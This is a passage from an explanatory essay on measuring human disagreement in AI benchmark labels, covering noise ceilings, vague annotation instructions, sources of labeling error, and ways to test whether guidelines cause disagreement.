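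Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement whenever the overall score is below 80%. They justify this threshold by saying that a coin-flipper has a 2% chance of reaching 80% on 30 items. But the binomial formula gives 0.07%, and 2% is the chance of reaching 70%. Separate results are useful at any overall score, as long as each level has enough items.

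### Vague instructions

All of these calculations treat the disagreement as fixed. *AI Versus Human-Level Performance, Part 2*, a letter in the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that developers should first try to reduce it. Its example is a factory where people label photographs of phones as scratched or not. Everyone ignores scratches shorter than 1 mm and reports those longer than 3 mm, but people differ on the ones in between. If a second person disagrees with the answer key on one phone in ten, the human baseline is 90%. Building a model that scores 91% would achieve little. The letter recommends agreeing on a minimum length for reporting a scratch, such as 1.5 mm, which would raise the scores of both people and models.

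Under this view, a noise ceiling computed from the old labels would mostly measure how bad the annotators' instructions were. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) likewise lists vague or incomplete guidelines as a cause of disagreement between annotators.

Clearer instructions can't remove every disagreement among annotators. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) distinguishes annotation errors, such as misread instructions, from differences that reflect ambiguity or personal judgement. It cites a study of two datasets in which people chose the better of two chatbot answers. Annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were due purely to errors.

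A rule can produce agreement without improving the labels. If annotators had to mark every comment with an exclamation mark as excited, they would agree almost perfectly, but the labels would no longer show how people read the comments. A factory's 1.5 mm limit for scratches on phones doesn't have this problem, because the factory decides what counts as a scratched phone. A rule could make radiologists agree on a disputed X-ray, but only further evidence about the patient would show whether they were right.

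### Finding the cause of a disagreement

An evaluator can start by asking the same people the same questions again later, to see whether their answers are stable. Suppose the answers to every yes-or-no question split 60–40. If everyone holds a fixed view, people agree with themselves 100% of the time and with each other 52% of the time. If everyone is instead undecided and says yes with 60% probability each time, both rates are 52%. In *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, annotators agreed with themselves more than with each other on every dataset but one, which contained many poor-quality labels. Much of the disagreement in that study was therefore between people with fairly stable views.

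Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, turn this idea into a statistical model. For questions with one true answer, they divide the error in a label into three parts:

error = difficulty of the item + tendency of the annotator + variation within the annotator

Some labeling errors come from the difficulty of the item, as when an ambiguous claim misleads many people. Others come from an annotator's tendencies. Someone without medical training, for example, may consistently misjudge health claims. Others come from inconsistency, since a tired annotator may get an easy question right one day and wrong the next. Separating the last two sources requires the same people to label the same items more than once. Chew and colleagues also extend the model to questions on which each annotator may have a different true answer.

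Repeated answers can't show why two people hold different stable views. They may interpret the instructions differently, for example if only one thinks "scratched" includes 2 mm marks. Or they may understand the task the same way but read a sarcastic comment differently. Asking for their reasons helps to distinguish these cases. If they describe different rules, the problem is probably in the instructions. If they cite the same rule but answer differently, they more likely differ in judgement.

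The most direct way to test whether the instructions cause the disagreement is to rewrite them and randomly assign new annotators to the old or the new version. If agreement on the same items rises from 52% to 95% under the new version, most of the disagreement came from the instructions, provided the new rule still fits the purpose of the benchmark. If agreement barely changes after several careful rewrites, the disagreement probably comes from the items or from people's judgement. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) points out that both causes can affect the same labels. The evaluator should therefore compute the noise ceiling from the labels collected under the better instructions.

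When people disagree on a question, the ceiling depends on the information the model is given. If people have fixed views and split 60–40, a model predicting an unknown person's answer can reach at most 60%. If the model is also told who the person is and given enough of their earlier labels, it could in principle reach 100%.
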